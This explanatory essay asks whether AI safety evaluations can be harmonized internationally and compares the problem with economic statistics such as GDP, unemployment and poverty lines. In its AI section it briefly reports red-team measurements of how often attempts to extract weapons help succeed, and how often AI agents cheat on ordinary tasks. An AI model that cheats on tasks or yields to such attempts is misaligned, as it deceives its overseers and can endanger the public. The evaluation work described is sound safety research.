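# Can AI safety evaluations be harmonized across countries without being gamed or losing local relevance?

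## What AI safety evaluations and official statistics measure

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or tends to do, that could cause serious harm. The companies that build the most capable models run such tests before release, and several governments have set up institutes that run their own. Harmonizing the tests means getting everyone to use the same standard, so that results can be compared across countries. Statisticians have worked on a similar problem since the late 1940s, when international organizations began to write common rules for economic figures such as gross domestic product. The political economists Daniel DeRock and Daniel Mügge argue in *The statistical trilemma* (2026) that a complex statistic can have at most two of three virtues: comparability across countries, rules tight enough to prevent manipulation, and a good fit to local conditions.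 Whether AI testing faces the same limit is an open question.

The question matters now because AI models are used across borders, while most testing stays within one country. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. Use is very uneven, with over half the population using them in some countries but probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They add that most efforts to manage the risks are still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have started to write some of them into law.

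This arrangement caused trouble in September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic launched new models on the 22nd, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has typically tested such models before release, reportedly had to wait. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House had asked both firms not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. But AISI has since published results on a later OpenAI model. Officials who cannot test a model themselves have to rely on someone else's results, which are useful only if they know how the tests were done. Fortune (2026) had reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for vetting new models, and that companies could choose whether to take part.

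### A test from task to threshold

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can break into computer systems. For this task, they set up a small website with a security flaw and hide a string of characters behind the flaw. They give the model a prompt, which is the text instructing it to find the string, and tools such as a command line. The model works until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on how much text it may process, measured in tokens (pieces of words). A grader, which can be a few lines of code, then compares the answer with the hidden string. For an open-ended task, such as writing a plan, testers need human experts or a second language model that marks answers against a scoring guide. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends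 checking the second model's marks against human marks on a sample.

Testers repeat each task because a model's output varies from run to run, and some variation remains even when they set the deliberate randomness to zero. They then have to decide how to combine the results. They can report the average success rate, which describes a typical attempt, or they can count the task as solved if any of five attempts works. The second measure, called pass@5, describes an attacker who can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model with an average success rate of 20% would therefore have a 67% chance of solving the task within five attempts.

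AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and reported the average success rate. It grouped the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them: 18 suit people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners, and 8 suit experts with at least ten years' experience. On these tasks, the best open-weight model did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier.

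The number of tasks and their mix of difficulty affect a model's scores. The model attempts each of the eight expert tasks five times, so one success more or fewer in those 40 attempts changes the expert average by 2.5 percentage points. Of the 70 tasks overall, 43 are in the two easier levels. Another institute with equally good tasks but a harder mix would get a lower overall average from the same model.

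Scores also depend on elicitation, which is the adjustment of prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. A poor prompt or a low token limit can make a capable model look weak. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the downloadable models because it did no special elicitation for them. In a separate piece, AISI warned that the usual limits on how long a model may work could hide the upper end of what current models can do in hacking tasks. Testers can also overestimate a model if they tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the final result, since the model may score lower on new ones. The Network therefore advises testers to split the questions, with roughly 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final result.

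A threshold gives a score consequences by setting a level of capability at which a developer or government has committed to act. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that the company's model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rulebook for dangerous capabilities. With suitable tools and access, a model at that level can discover security flaws that nobody knew about and develop working attacks on many well-protected systems, and it needs no step-by-step human help. OpenAI responded by slowing the release and restricting the strongest cyber features to a small group of testers, as Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*.

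That description of the level contains no percentage, so someone has to judge whether the scores amount to "many well-protected systems". In this case, the developer made that judgment. The developer can also change the threshold. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra came close to the critical level. Some dangerous capabilities had no threshold to begin with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a version of Anthropic's policy in which the company listed capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but put off setting the thresholds.

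### Capability, tendency and safeguards

"Safety evaluation" covers tests that measure different things. A capability test measures whether a model can do a task at all. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes one such test of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. The model had to break into a simulated company network that had no deliberately built way in. AISI ran the test with the cyber safeguards switched off, and notes that the results therefore do not describe the product the public uses.

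A test of tendency (the Network's word is propensity) measures how often a model does something, whether or not anyone wants it to. For example, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan runs 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which the agent cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. These rates measure conduct, and a more capable model does not necessarily cheat more often.

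Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections withstand attacks. Gray Swan tries to persuade models to help with chemical or biological weapons and reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. By the formula for repeated attempts, 100 independent attempts with a 1.4% chance each would succeed at least once with a probability of about 76%. This is a rough illustration of how much a score depends on whether it covers one attempt or many. It is not a forecast, because real attempts are not independent, and a filter that stops a trick once will probably stop it again.

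A model can be very good at hacking, rarely cheat and resist most attempts at misuse. Two governments that want to exchange results therefore first have to settle which of these properties they are measuring, and in which version of the model.

Developers have the fullest access for testing because they hold the model and can run it with or without its safeguards. Government institutes such as AISI and private testers such as Gray Swan have only the access that developers provide. An outsider cannot switch off a closed model's safeguards without the developer's help, so AISI's hacking test of Astra depended on OpenAI's cooperation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for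 "appropriate" access for them but, as the paper notes, does not specify what that means in practice.

### GDP, the deficit and inflation

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year or a quarter, with nothing counted twice. If a baker buys flour for 40 euros and sells the bread for 100, the bakery adds 60 euros to GDP, and the value of the flour is counted at the miller and the farmer. National statistical offices compile the figure from surveys, tax records and company accounts, following an international manual, the System of National Accounts. *The Politics of Global Statistical Harmonization* (DeRock, 2022) describes how economic data of this kind form the background to the conditions that international organizations attach to loans to governments. *International economic statistics* (2020) adds that governments use such figures to monitor economic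 agreements, and investors use them to assess countries.

The government deficit is the amount by which public spending exceeds public revenue in a year, usually expressed as a share of GDP. A government that spends 480 billion euros and takes in 450 billion, in an economy of 1,000 billion, has a deficit of 3%. The European Union's treaties set 3% of GDP as the reference value. A euro country that stays above it and fails to correct its deficit can face fines, and a country that wants to adopt the euro normally has to get below it. National authorities compile the figures and send them to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, which checks them. Each state therefore supplies the figures used to judge its own budget, much as OpenAI judged Astra against its own threshold. The ratio can also change while the budget stays the same. If statisticians revise their estimate of GDP to 1,100 billion,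 the 3% deficit becomes 2.7%.

Consumer price inflation is the rate at which the prices households pay rise. The statistical office tracks the prices of a basket of goods and services, weighting each item by its share of household spending. If the basket is 30% food and 70% rent, a 10% rise in food prices and a 2% rise in rents give inflation of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4%. With the weights reversed, the same price changes give 7.6%. Central banks use this figure to guide policy, governments use it to adjust pensions and payments on some bonds, and in Belgium and Luxembourg wages rise automatically with a national price index. A country that wants to join the euro must also keep its inflation close to that of the EU members with the best record on price stability.

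People notice when an official statistic is no longer credible. The International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025) describes how Argentina's official inflation rate diverged from independent estimates in the mid-2000s. By 2007, private analysts put inflation at up to three times the official rate. Investors pulled their money out, and policymakers had no accurate figures to work with.

### Harmonizing methods and harmonizing products

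Countries that want comparable statistics can harmonize either outputs or inputs, as the French statistician Alain Desrosières (2000) explained in *Measurement and its Uses*. To harmonize outputs, they define a variable together, such as the yearly percentage change in consumer prices, and each country measures it by its own means. One office might send price collectors into shops while another uses checkout data from supermarkets. National accountants have long worked this way. Harmonizing inputs, which Desrosières considered more ambitious, requires every country to collect and process the data in the same way, from the choice of shops to the arithmetic. In a chapter of DeRock's book, DeRock and Mügge call the first approach the harmonization of products and the second the harmonization of methods.

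Harmonizing products is easier than harmonizing methods, and it lets each office work with the data it has. But a reader comparing two inflation rates cannot tell how much of the gap comes from prices and how much from procedure. Common methods remove much of that doubt if every office follows them, and they give an office fewer ways to make its government look good. However, a procedure that suits one country can fail in another. DeRock and Mügge give the example of supermarket prices, which are a poor guide to the cost of living where people grow most of their own food.

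For AI, harmonizing products would mean that every institute reports the same kind of result, such as a success rate on expert-level hacking tasks, but uses its own tasks, prompts and token limits. Harmonizing methods would mean that they all run the same code on the same tasks with the same settings. The choice is more pressing than in economic statistics, where two countries' GDP figures should differ because their economies do. Two institutes that test the same ability in the same version of a model should get the same result, apart from chance variation. If they don't, a difference in procedure is the likely cause.

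The Network takes a middle position. It advises testers to always use the same scoring criteria and graders for all the models in a comparison, but to choose prompts and settings according to what they want to learn. To measure what a model can do, they may need to write a different prompt for each one, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's abilities. Two institutes could follow this advice exactly and still report different numbers for the same model because one is better at eliciting its abilities.

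## Three demands on a shared measure and why they conflict

Two institutes can follow the same advice and report different numbers, a problem national statistical offices know well. In *The statistical trilemma*, DeRock and Mügge argue that better rules can reduce this problem only by creating another. They start with three things that users of economic statistics want from a standard (the manual or resolution that sets out what offices should measure and how).

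Harmonization, as DeRock and Mügge use the term, requires a common standard but not common methods of collecting data. Prescriptiveness means that the rules are clear and detailed enough to keep the person applying them from choosing whatever is convenient. For instance, the 2008 edition of the manual for GDP has more than 600 pages, and over 40 handbooks and guides supplement it. Local relevance, which DeRock and Mügge call suitability, means that a measure's concept and procedure fit the country. They require only that there be no glaring mismatch between measure and country, and that the mismatch not vary enormously from one country to the next.

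The demands conflict because countries differ. If statisticians write one detailed rule for everyone, it will suit the economies they had in mind and fit others badly. If they let offices adapt the rule, the fit improves, but figures with the same name come from different procedures, and a government can pick the procedure that makes it look best. DeRock and Mügge call this mock comparability, where every country formally follows the standard but nobody can compare the results. The remaining option is for each country to write its own detailed rules. These can fit well and be hard to manipulate, but the result is fragmentation, with as many measures as there are countries.

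### Who counts as unemployed

The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is everyone employed or unemployed. In 1982, a conference of labour statisticians set a standard for the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, that counts people as unemployed if they have no work, are available for work and are looking for it. The International Conference of Labour Statisticians' *Resolution concerning statistics of work, employment and labour underutilization* (2013) replaced the 1982 standard but kept all three criteria.

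The criteria become harder to apply once someone has to write a questionnaire. A person counts as employed after one hour of work for pay or profit in a week, which DeRock and Mügge call a remarkably low bar. The conference chose it so that the figures would cover part-time, casual and sporadic work and capture all the labour that goes into production. Availability is also awkward, because jobless people who are busy with a course in a country that offers cheap retraining do not count as unemployed. Looking for work is only possible where there is somewhere to look, and informal work makes up more than 90% of employment in many countries of sub-Saharan Africa, compared with about 10% in many Western European ones. A farmer who lives far from any employer may badly want a job but have nowhere to apply.

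DeRock and Mügge illustrate the pressure to adapt with the Philippines, which changed its definition of unemployment in April 2005. They say the country adopted the three criteria but relaxed the one on job search, so that some people counted as unemployed without having looked for a job, for example because they believed there were none or because of bad weather. The National Statistical Coordination Board's *Adoption of a New Official Definition of Unemployment* (2004) shows that the Philippines already counted such people before the change, and the 1982 standard allowed countries to relax the search criterion in certain situations. The new definition added the test of availability and tightened the rule for people who had given up looking, who now counted only if they had searched within the past six months. The change therefore brought the Philippines closer to the international standard.

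It also cut the unemployment rate by more than a third. The Philippine Statistics Authority's *Philippine Labor Force Survey April 2005 (Preliminary Results)* (2005) gives a rate of 12.9% under the old definition and 8.3% under the new one, from the same interviews, a difference of about 1.9 million people. Of the 2.9 million who remained unemployed under the new definition, about 1.5 million had not looked for work in the previous week. Leaving them out would lower the rate to roughly 4%, or somewhat more with a longer window for the job search. The Philippines could have defended either 8.3% or something near 4% as consistent with the ILO standard of the time. This supports the diagnosis of mock comparability better than DeRock and Mügge's account of the case does, because the standard itself allowed the leeway.

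Critics suspected that the government wanted a lower unemployment figure. Nicolas (2005), in *Statistical Trick Makes 1.9 Million Jobless Disappear*, attacked a press release from the presidential palace that announced a "fall" in unemployment and credited the government's job creation. Two months earlier, Pascua and Virola, who headed the board's staff, had answered similar suspicions in *Who Are the Unemployed in the Philippines?* (2005). They pointed out that Philippine statisticians had calculated the rate both ways since 1987, that a working group had recommended the change in 1992, and that only 10 of the 88 countries with regular labour force surveys did not test whether people were available for work.

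The review that led to the new definition began with a memorandum from the president's office, but the statisticians were open about the definition's effect. The Philippine Statistics Authority (2005) had published January's rate under both definitions, 11.3% and 7.3%, before the switch, and the board ordered another year of figures under both after it. Even by the old definition, unemployment fell slightly in the year to April, from 13.7% to 12.9%. There was a good case for the new definition, but Nicolas rejected it along with the publicity, objecting that it removed jobless people from the count by fiat.

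Nigeria shows what happens when a country applies the common rule strictly. Its headline unemployment rate for the end of 2020 was 33.3%, which counted people who worked between 1 and 19 hours a week as unemployed. In 2023 it switched to the one-hour rule and reported 4.1%. The World Bank's *Nigeria’s dichotomy* cautions that the survey also changed and that the pandemic had pushed the earlier figure up. Nigerian unemployment by the international definition was also in single digits before 2018.

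The National Bureau of Statistics' *NLFS FAQ* (2023) gives international comparison as one reason for the one-hour rule, and the new rate is close to the 4.7% for Western and Central Africa. But Newsday's *Nigeria's unemployment rate falls to 4.1% using new methodology* (2023) reported that analysts called it an undercount. About a third of Nigerians live in poverty, and only 11.8% of workers are mainly in wage jobs. People without savings or benefits cannot afford a long search, so they take whatever work they find. The World Bank found that unemployment was, if anything, higher in richer households.

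### Poverty lines

A national poverty line is the level of income or spending below which a country counts someone as poor. Most developing countries start with the cost of a minimum number of calories, estimated from survey data on households near the line, and add an allowance for other needs. The method can be exact, and it fits the country because it uses local prices and habits. But someone looking for a job may need only food and clothing in a poor country, and also a phone, transport and internet access in a richer one. A poverty rate of 20% can therefore describe very different living conditions in two countries.

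The World Bank has tried to get round this fragmentation by setting its own poverty line. In 1990 it chose one US dollar a day, because the national lines of several of the poorest countries were close to that amount. In 2015 it raised the line to $1.90 at purchasing power parities, which are exchange rates that allow for differences in price levels. The new line was the average of the 15 lowest in a sample of 74 national lines. It therefore cannot be higher than any of the other 59, so in those countries fewer people will generally fall below the international line than below the national one.

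The bank later added lines at $3.20 and $5.50 a day. About a quarter of the world's population fell below $3.20 and almost half below $5.50. DeRock and Mügge take the extra lines as a tacit admission that no single line suits every country. They think any level the bank picked would fit some countries badly, so a better number would not help.

### The value of foreign investment

Foreign direct investment is when a person or company in one country takes an active stake in a business in another. An earlier version of DeRock and Mügge's article uses it to show how a standard can be strict at one step and loose at the next. The international manual sets the threshold for an active stake at 10% of the business, which is arbitrary but leaves little room for discretion.

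The manual is much less strict about how to measure the stock of investment, which is the current value of all the stakes that foreigners hold. Suppose a foreign company bought a factory for 10 million euros in 1995. The factory is now worth 25 million according to its accounts, or 60 million judging by the share prices of similar companies. The purchase price is out of date, the accounts may be skewed, and the factory has no share price of its own because nobody trades its shares. The manual permits seven valuation methods because the best one depends on the case.

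Damgaard and Elkjaer (2014) applied the methods to Denmark and got estimates of its inward stock ranging from 22% to 156% of GDP, all of which comply with the standard. DeRock and Mügge expect governments to use such leeway to their advantage. The Danish figures show how much leeway there is, though they are not evidence that Denmark or anyone else has exploited it.

### A fixed limit or a tendency

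The abstract of *The statistical trilemma* states the stronger claim that a complex statistic can satisfy only two of the three demands at once. Elsewhere, DeRock and Mügge claim only that a standard which does as well as possible on two demands will do worse on the third. Their account of GDP fits this weaker claim. They find that GDP is not completely rigid and that its figures are comparable in more than name, but that it is less prescriptive and less locally relevant than many users would like. A standard can meet each of the three demands in part.

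The word "complex" also narrows the claim, which covered statistics in general in the earlier version. An office that counts registered births has few choices to make, and a birth is much the same event everywhere, so one strict rule can serve most countries well.

Even for complex statistics, a standard could in principle meet all three demands by including its own exceptions. It might require one questionnaire where informal work exceeds half of employment and another where it does not. This rule would be the same for all countries, leave statistical offices no choice and fit both kinds of economy. Purchasing power parities already do something similar when they adjust the international poverty line to local prices. But whoever writes the standard would have to foresee every difference that matters, and someone would have to decide which questionnaire each country should use. The two questionnaires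 might also measure different things, and then their results would not be comparable even though both followed the standard.

The trilemma is therefore better read as a tendency that grows stronger as countries become less alike. DeRock and Mügge partly agree. They consider the conflict milder for the debt figures of euro countries, which are relatively similar, although governments there still use what little discretion they have.

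How well a measure fits also depends on the question. Nigeria's 4.1% unemployment rate reasonably measures the share of the labour force that has no work at all and is looking for some. It is a poor guide to hardship, and the ILO's *Unemployment rate* warns against using the rate that way. The same text notes that for tracking one economy's ups and downs, keeping the definition unchanged matters much more than exactly which definition is used.

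Offices can also publish several figures from one survey, as the Philippines and Nigeria both did and as the 2013 resolution encourages. People who want a job and are available but have not looked for one now belong to the "potential labour force", which offices can report alongside the unemployed. Extra figures help specialists more than newspaper readers, who will probably see only the headline rate. According to the ILO's *Indicator 8.5.2*, the agency often calculates rates itself from the raw answers to national surveys. This makes the arithmetic uniform, but the survey questions still differ, which can produce different rates even when every office follows the guidelines.

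Revising a standard to improve its fit also makes results harder to compare. The 2013 resolution stopped treating people who farm mainly to feed their own household as employed, partly because the old category was too broad to be very informative about the job market. In international databases, the share of Rwandan women in the labour force then fell from 84% in 2014 to 52% in 2019. In the World Bank's *Has women’s LFP rate in Rwanda fallen from 84% in 2014*, the economist Kathleen Beegle attributes most of the drop to the new definition, though she had not checked the underlying data. Until every country has switched, such figures are hard to compare across borders as well as over time.

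Statisticians who work on harmonization describe the conflict more cautiously than DeRock and Mügge do. Baldacci, Stoop and Japec (2016) write in *Models of harmonization* that there "may be" trade-offs between comparability and other qualities, such as relevance, accuracy and timeliness. They found that European offices mostly harmonize outputs, which lets them allow for national conditions and keeps costs down. *Beyond code of practice* describes trade-offs between the principles of statistical quality as common in practice.

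*Standards as the backbone for official statistics* points to a cause that governments could address. Experts from rich countries write most of the standards, while statisticians from poorer countries often cannot afford to attend the meetings. Paying for their travel might well produce standards that fit more countries. But economies would still differ, and changing a rule to suit one group better may make it suit another less well.

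Even a standard that gives up local relevance may not produce comparable figures. Countries share fairly strict rules for recording trade in goods, and one country's recorded exports to another should roughly match the other's recorded imports. DeRock and Mügge note that the two figures often differ widely, partly because of measurement error. In their scheme, a standard can meet at most two of the three demands, and some meet fewer.

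Nobody appears to have published a direct criticism of the trilemma. *The national accounting paradox* (2021), which draws on interviews with two dozen leading statisticians, reaches the related conclusion that the pursuit of comparability and coherence has made economic data less faithful to economic life. But Mügge co-wrote that article too, so it is not independent support. DeRock and Mügge also chose their cases to illustrate the argument, so the cases show that the conflict occurs in several important statistics, but not how often a well-designed standard could avoid it.

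## GDP: one definition, many national estimates

GDP should be an easy case for harmonization, because nearly every country compiles it from the same manual, the System of National Accounts (SNA). The United Nations published the first SNA in 1953 and now revises the manual with four other international organizations, most recently in 2025. EU law requires member states to follow a European version, but other countries follow the manual by choice. *UNSC Endorses Proposed Changes to SNA* (2024), an article in the five organizations' newsletter, SNA News and Notes, points out that nobody can enforce the recommendations or call them mandatory. The manual defines GDP fairly firmly but leaves countries more freedom in how they estimate it.

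### What counts as production

The definition starts with the production boundary, which separates activity that counts towards GDP from activity that does not. Anything people produce for sale counts, and so do goods that households make for their own use, such as the rice a family grows and eats. Most services that people provide for their own household, such as cooking that rice, do not count.

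The statisticians who revised the manual in 1993 brought fetching water inside the boundary because they decided that it produces a good, by making water available where people need it. They left unpaid midwifery outside because it is a service. DeRock, who studied the reports of their meetings, found that they could not come up with one short definition to explain all these decisions. They used general guidance and lists of examples instead.

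GDP excludes a lot of unpaid household work. In data from 64 countries, women spend about three times as long as men on unpaid care, and their daily average ranges from 2 hours 48 minutes in Taiwan to 5 hours 45 minutes in Iraq. If a man marries his housekeeper and stops paying her, GDP falls even if the housekeeping stays the same. As countries industrialize, families start paying for meals and childcare, and GDP rises by the full price even though they used to do part of that work themselves.

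A former member of the group that revises the manual told DeRock that housework matters but is very hard to value, and that nobody would know whether countries were valuing it consistently. The worry is reasonable, because four hours of looking after one's own child could add 40 euros to GDP at a childminder's wage of 10 euros an hour, or 120 euros if the parent normally earns 30. Leaving housework out avoids having to choose between these wages, but it makes GDP describe economies less well, especially where households do more for themselves. DeRock replies that statisticians already accept rough estimates for informal businesses and for the rent homeowners would pay if they were renting their homes. In his view, housework is still excluded largely because each edition of the manual kept the exclusion from the previous one.

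Later editions did add other things. The 1993 manual added the services banks provide as intermediaries and more guidance on informal businesses. The 2008 manual reclassified research and weapons systems as investment. A company's 10 million euros of research spending, previously deducted as a cost of production, now stays in GDP. DeRock and Mügge conclude that the additions mostly suited rich countries, which have the large banks, laboratories and arms budgets. Countries with little research may leave it out. *International economic statistics* describes another disadvantage for poor countries: if they can only sell their products cheaply, the statistics record low productivity.

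The UN Economic and Social Council's *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) records that the council adopted the latest edition without a vote in June 2025. Three of its changes can alter GDP itself:

- Data that organizations collect and use in production now count as an asset, which statisticians value by adding up the cost of producing them.
- Government services that have no price, such as state schooling, now include a return on the buildings and equipment as well as the running costs.
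- Central banks now count as consuming their own services, which raises the value added of commercial banks.

Another change affects net domestic product, which is GDP minus the wear and tear on buildings and machines. Statisticians will now also subtract the oil, minerals and other natural resources that a country uses up, which lowers an oil exporter's net product without changing its GDP. The IMF's *Recent updates to the SNA and BPM* (2026) approximates the value of these resources in experimental estimates, using the operating surplus of the extractive industries.

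GDP still excludes unpaid housework, though the manual encourages countries to publish separate accounts for it. According to SNA News and Notes, none of the changes directly affects the government deficit. But the deficit as a share of GDP will fall wherever the new rules raise GDP.

### From source data to a total

The surveys and tax records behind GDP never cover the whole economy, so a statistical office must fill the gaps. For people who own their homes, it imputes a rent by estimating what similar homes would cost to rent. Otherwise GDP would fall whenever tenants bought their flats. The imputation is easy in a city full of rented flats but much harder in a village where everyone owns their home.

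The hidden economy, which covers undeclared work and illegal trade, requires more guesswork. Suppose a household survey finds 120,000 people working in construction, but building firms report only 100,000. The statistical office can multiply the 20,000 missing workers by an estimate of what each produces. Estimates of 25,000 and 40,000 euros might both be defensible, but the first adds 500 million euros to GDP and the second adds 800 million.

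Finally, the office has to reconcile its sources. It can calculate GDP from production, incomes or spending. The three totals should be equal, but in practice they differ, so statisticians adjust them. Under the manual, countries cannot move the production boundary or redefine investment, but they have considerable room to choose their sources, their methods and how much detail to compile.

These choices can determine whether a government breaks a rule. A country with a deficit of 3.2 billion euros and a GDP of 100 billion exceeds the EU's deficit limit of 3% of GDP. If its statisticians then include an estimate of hidden activity that raises GDP to 110 billion, the ratio falls to 2.9%, although the deficit has not changed. An increase in GDP of just under 7% would have been enough to reach the limit exactly.

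Honest uncertainty, gaming and falsification can all produce the same GDP, so whether anyone did something wrong depends on how the statisticians arrived at the extra 10 billion. In the construction example, an office that picks the most likely figure in good faith may still be off by hundreds of millions because of honest uncertainty. An office that picks 40,000 euros per worker because the deficit is close to the limit is gaming the figure, even if the manual permits the choice. An office that reports 40,000 missing workers when the survey found 20,000 is falsifying the data.

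National accounts are highly uncertain even when nobody manipulates them. *On the inaccuracies of macroeconomic observations* (Van Bergeijk, 2024) reproduces the error ranges that Dutch statisticians published with their accounts for 1950: 2–5% for wages, 5–10% for profits and 10–20% for household saving. Statistical offices rarely publish such ranges now. The British office says that it has no measure of the error in GDP and that the other G7 countries don't publish one either.

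Mismatches between trading partners' records illustrate the problem. *Globalization and the Growing Defects of International Economic Statistics* (Linsi and Mügge, 2017) reports that the United States' goods trade deficit with Mexico in 2014 was $54 billion by American figures and about $104 billion by Mexican ones. The paper found no sign that decades of harmonizing methods had reduced such errors. In principle, AI testers are better off because they can repeat the same test on the same model, which statisticians cannot do with a year of economic activity.

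### Greece's larger economy

In 2006 Greece announced that its economy was about 25% larger than previously thought. Eurostat's *Revision of Greek GDP for 1995-2006* attributes the revision to better sources: a population census, an updated family budget survey, and new surveys of construction, transport, hotels and restaurants. It mentions no illegal trade, although The Himalayan Times' *Greece to include black market in GDP* quoted the head of Greece's statistical service as saying that the new figure would include some money from smuggling, prostitution and money laundering.

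Greece had a motive to report a larger GDP. Dawn's *EU rejects Greece's upward GDP revision* noted that the country was still on the EU's list of budgetary offenders when it decided to revise its figures for the first time in 12 years. But Greece also had a reason for restraint, because countries with larger economies pay more into the EU budget. *Macro Monitor* (2007) expected negotiations over higher, retroactive Greek contributions.

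Eurostat sent two missions to Athens, with five experts from other member states, and checked the calculations in detail. The upward revision to GDP shrank from 26% to 9.6%. Eurostat said the difference came less from the data than from how the accountants had used them, especially when reconciling independent sources. Eurostat's explanation describes a faulty calculation and is not evidence of falsification. But it shows how much the result can depend on the last steps of the calculation, since the accountants had used the same surveys to arrive at an increase almost three times as large.

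Eurostat's *Provision of deficit and debt data for 2006* (2007) then put the Greek deficit for 2006 at 2.5% of the revised GDP and government debt at 95.3%. If the revision percentages for 2000 also apply to 2006, the deficit would have been about 2.7% and debt roughly 104% without any revision, and about 2.2% and 83% with the full 26% revision. On these figures, Greece would have met the 3% deficit limit that year with or without the revision, though the deficit figures later proved false for other reasons.

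### Old base years in Nigeria and India

Statistical offices measure the whole economy in detail only for a base year, then use smaller surveys and other indicators to estimate how each industry has grown since. If the base year is old, new industries may hardly appear in the total. Each country decides for itself when to update its base year, a step called rebasing.

Until 2014, Nigeria calculated its GDP using 1990 as the base year, when the country had practically no mobile phones and its film industry had barely started. When the statistical office moved the base year to 2010, its estimate of GDP for 2013 rose by 89%, to about $510 billion, and Nigeria overtook South Africa as Africa's largest economy. Telecommunications' share of GDP rose from under 1% to almost 9%. The revision did not make Nigerians any richer. The old estimate had followed an accepted method but was too low by almost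 half, so in this case a large upward revision made GDP more accurate.

An old base year can also distort estimates of growth. In its 2025 review of India's economy, the IMF gave the country's national accounts a C on a scale from A to D, meaning shortcomings in the data somewhat hampered its work. It criticized the 2011–12 base year, gaps between GDP measured by production and by spending, and the way India adjusted for prices, but it did not accuse India of falsifying anything.

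The criticism of the price adjustment is that it can show growth when output has not changed. For example, a factory buys materials for 60 million rupees and sells its products for 100 million, so its value added is 40 million. The next year it makes the same products from the same materials, but the materials cost 10% less, so its value added rises to 46 million. A statistical office that adjusts only for the price of the products, which has not changed, will report growth of 15%. An office that adjusts products and materials separately, which statisticians call double deflation, will correctly report none. In February 2026 India introduced a new GDP series with 2022–23 as the base year and double deflation in manufacturing.

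### Ireland's 26% growth

In July 2016, Ireland's Central Statistics Office announced that the economy had grown by 26.3% in 2015. Multinational companies had moved patents and other intellectual property to their Irish subsidiaries, and aircraft leasing companies had also moved assets to the country. If an Irish subsidiary owns a design and pays a factory in Asia to make the product, the sales count as Irish output, even if few people in Ireland worked on it.

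Ireland's statisticians had followed the international rules, but the GDP figure was a poor guide to how much Irish people earned or how much tax their government could raise. The same rules would have done little harm in a large economy with fewer foreign companies, so this is a clear case of a common standard fitting one country badly.

In 2017 Ireland added its own indicator, modified gross national income (GNI*). It leaves out profits that flow to foreign owners, depreciation of foreign-owned intellectual property and leased aircraft, and the income of companies that have only moved their headquarters to Ireland. For 2016, GNI* was about 189 billion euros, compared with a GDP of 276 billion. Government debt was 73% of GDP but 106% of GNI*.

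Ireland still reports GDP to Eurostat like every other member state, which keeps a comparable figure available, and it publishes a more relevant one, GNI*, alongside it. But GNI* has no counterpart in other countries, and EU rules still use GDP.

### Checking growth from space

Eurostat checked Greece's figures, but most countries have no such outside inspector, and some have governments that can punish statisticians for reporting bad news. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used satellite images to test whether autocracies exaggerate their growth. Places usually get brighter at night as their economies grow, and a government would have to install many lights to fake this.

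The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the same title describes the data, which cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. Martinez compared night-time brightness with reported GDP and used an index by the organization Freedom House to rate how democratic each country was. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), sets out the basic equation:

ln(GDP) = *a* · ln(lights) + *b* · autocracy + *c* · autocracy · ln(lights) + country and year effects

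The coefficient *a* is an elasticity, so if lights grow by 1%, reported GDP grows by about *a*%. The country effects remove permanent differences between countries, such as a habit of lighting motorways, and the year effects remove changes that affect every country at once. If *c* is positive, autocracies report more GDP growth than democracies for the same growth in lights.

Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. In the Harris School of Public Policy's interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* (2022), he said that only five of the 20 fastest-growing countries in the official data were democracies. After his correction, ten were.

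Autocracies might differ from democracies in other ways that affect lights. In the draft, Martinez checked for differences in industry, urbanization, access to electricity and the competence of statistical offices, and none explained the gap. He also looked at poor countries that qualified for cheap loans and grants from the World Bank. The gap appeared only after a country became too rich to qualify. While a country still qualifies, its government has a reason not to exaggerate, because looking richer could end the aid.

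The exaggeration was also concentrated in government spending and investment. Martinez found none in exports and imports, which trading partners record as well. This is probably the most useful result for anyone designing a shared measure of economies or AI models, because it suggests that outside checks prevent exaggeration only in the parts of a figure they cover.

The size of the exaggeration is less certain than its direction. The draft, which covered fewer countries and years, put it at 15% to 30% for the most autocratic governments. Lights are also a rough measure of the economy, since a bank and a warehouse may be equally bright. *Poverty Mapping* (2026) describes Swedish data in which lights tracked the number of people and businesses better than they tracked wages.

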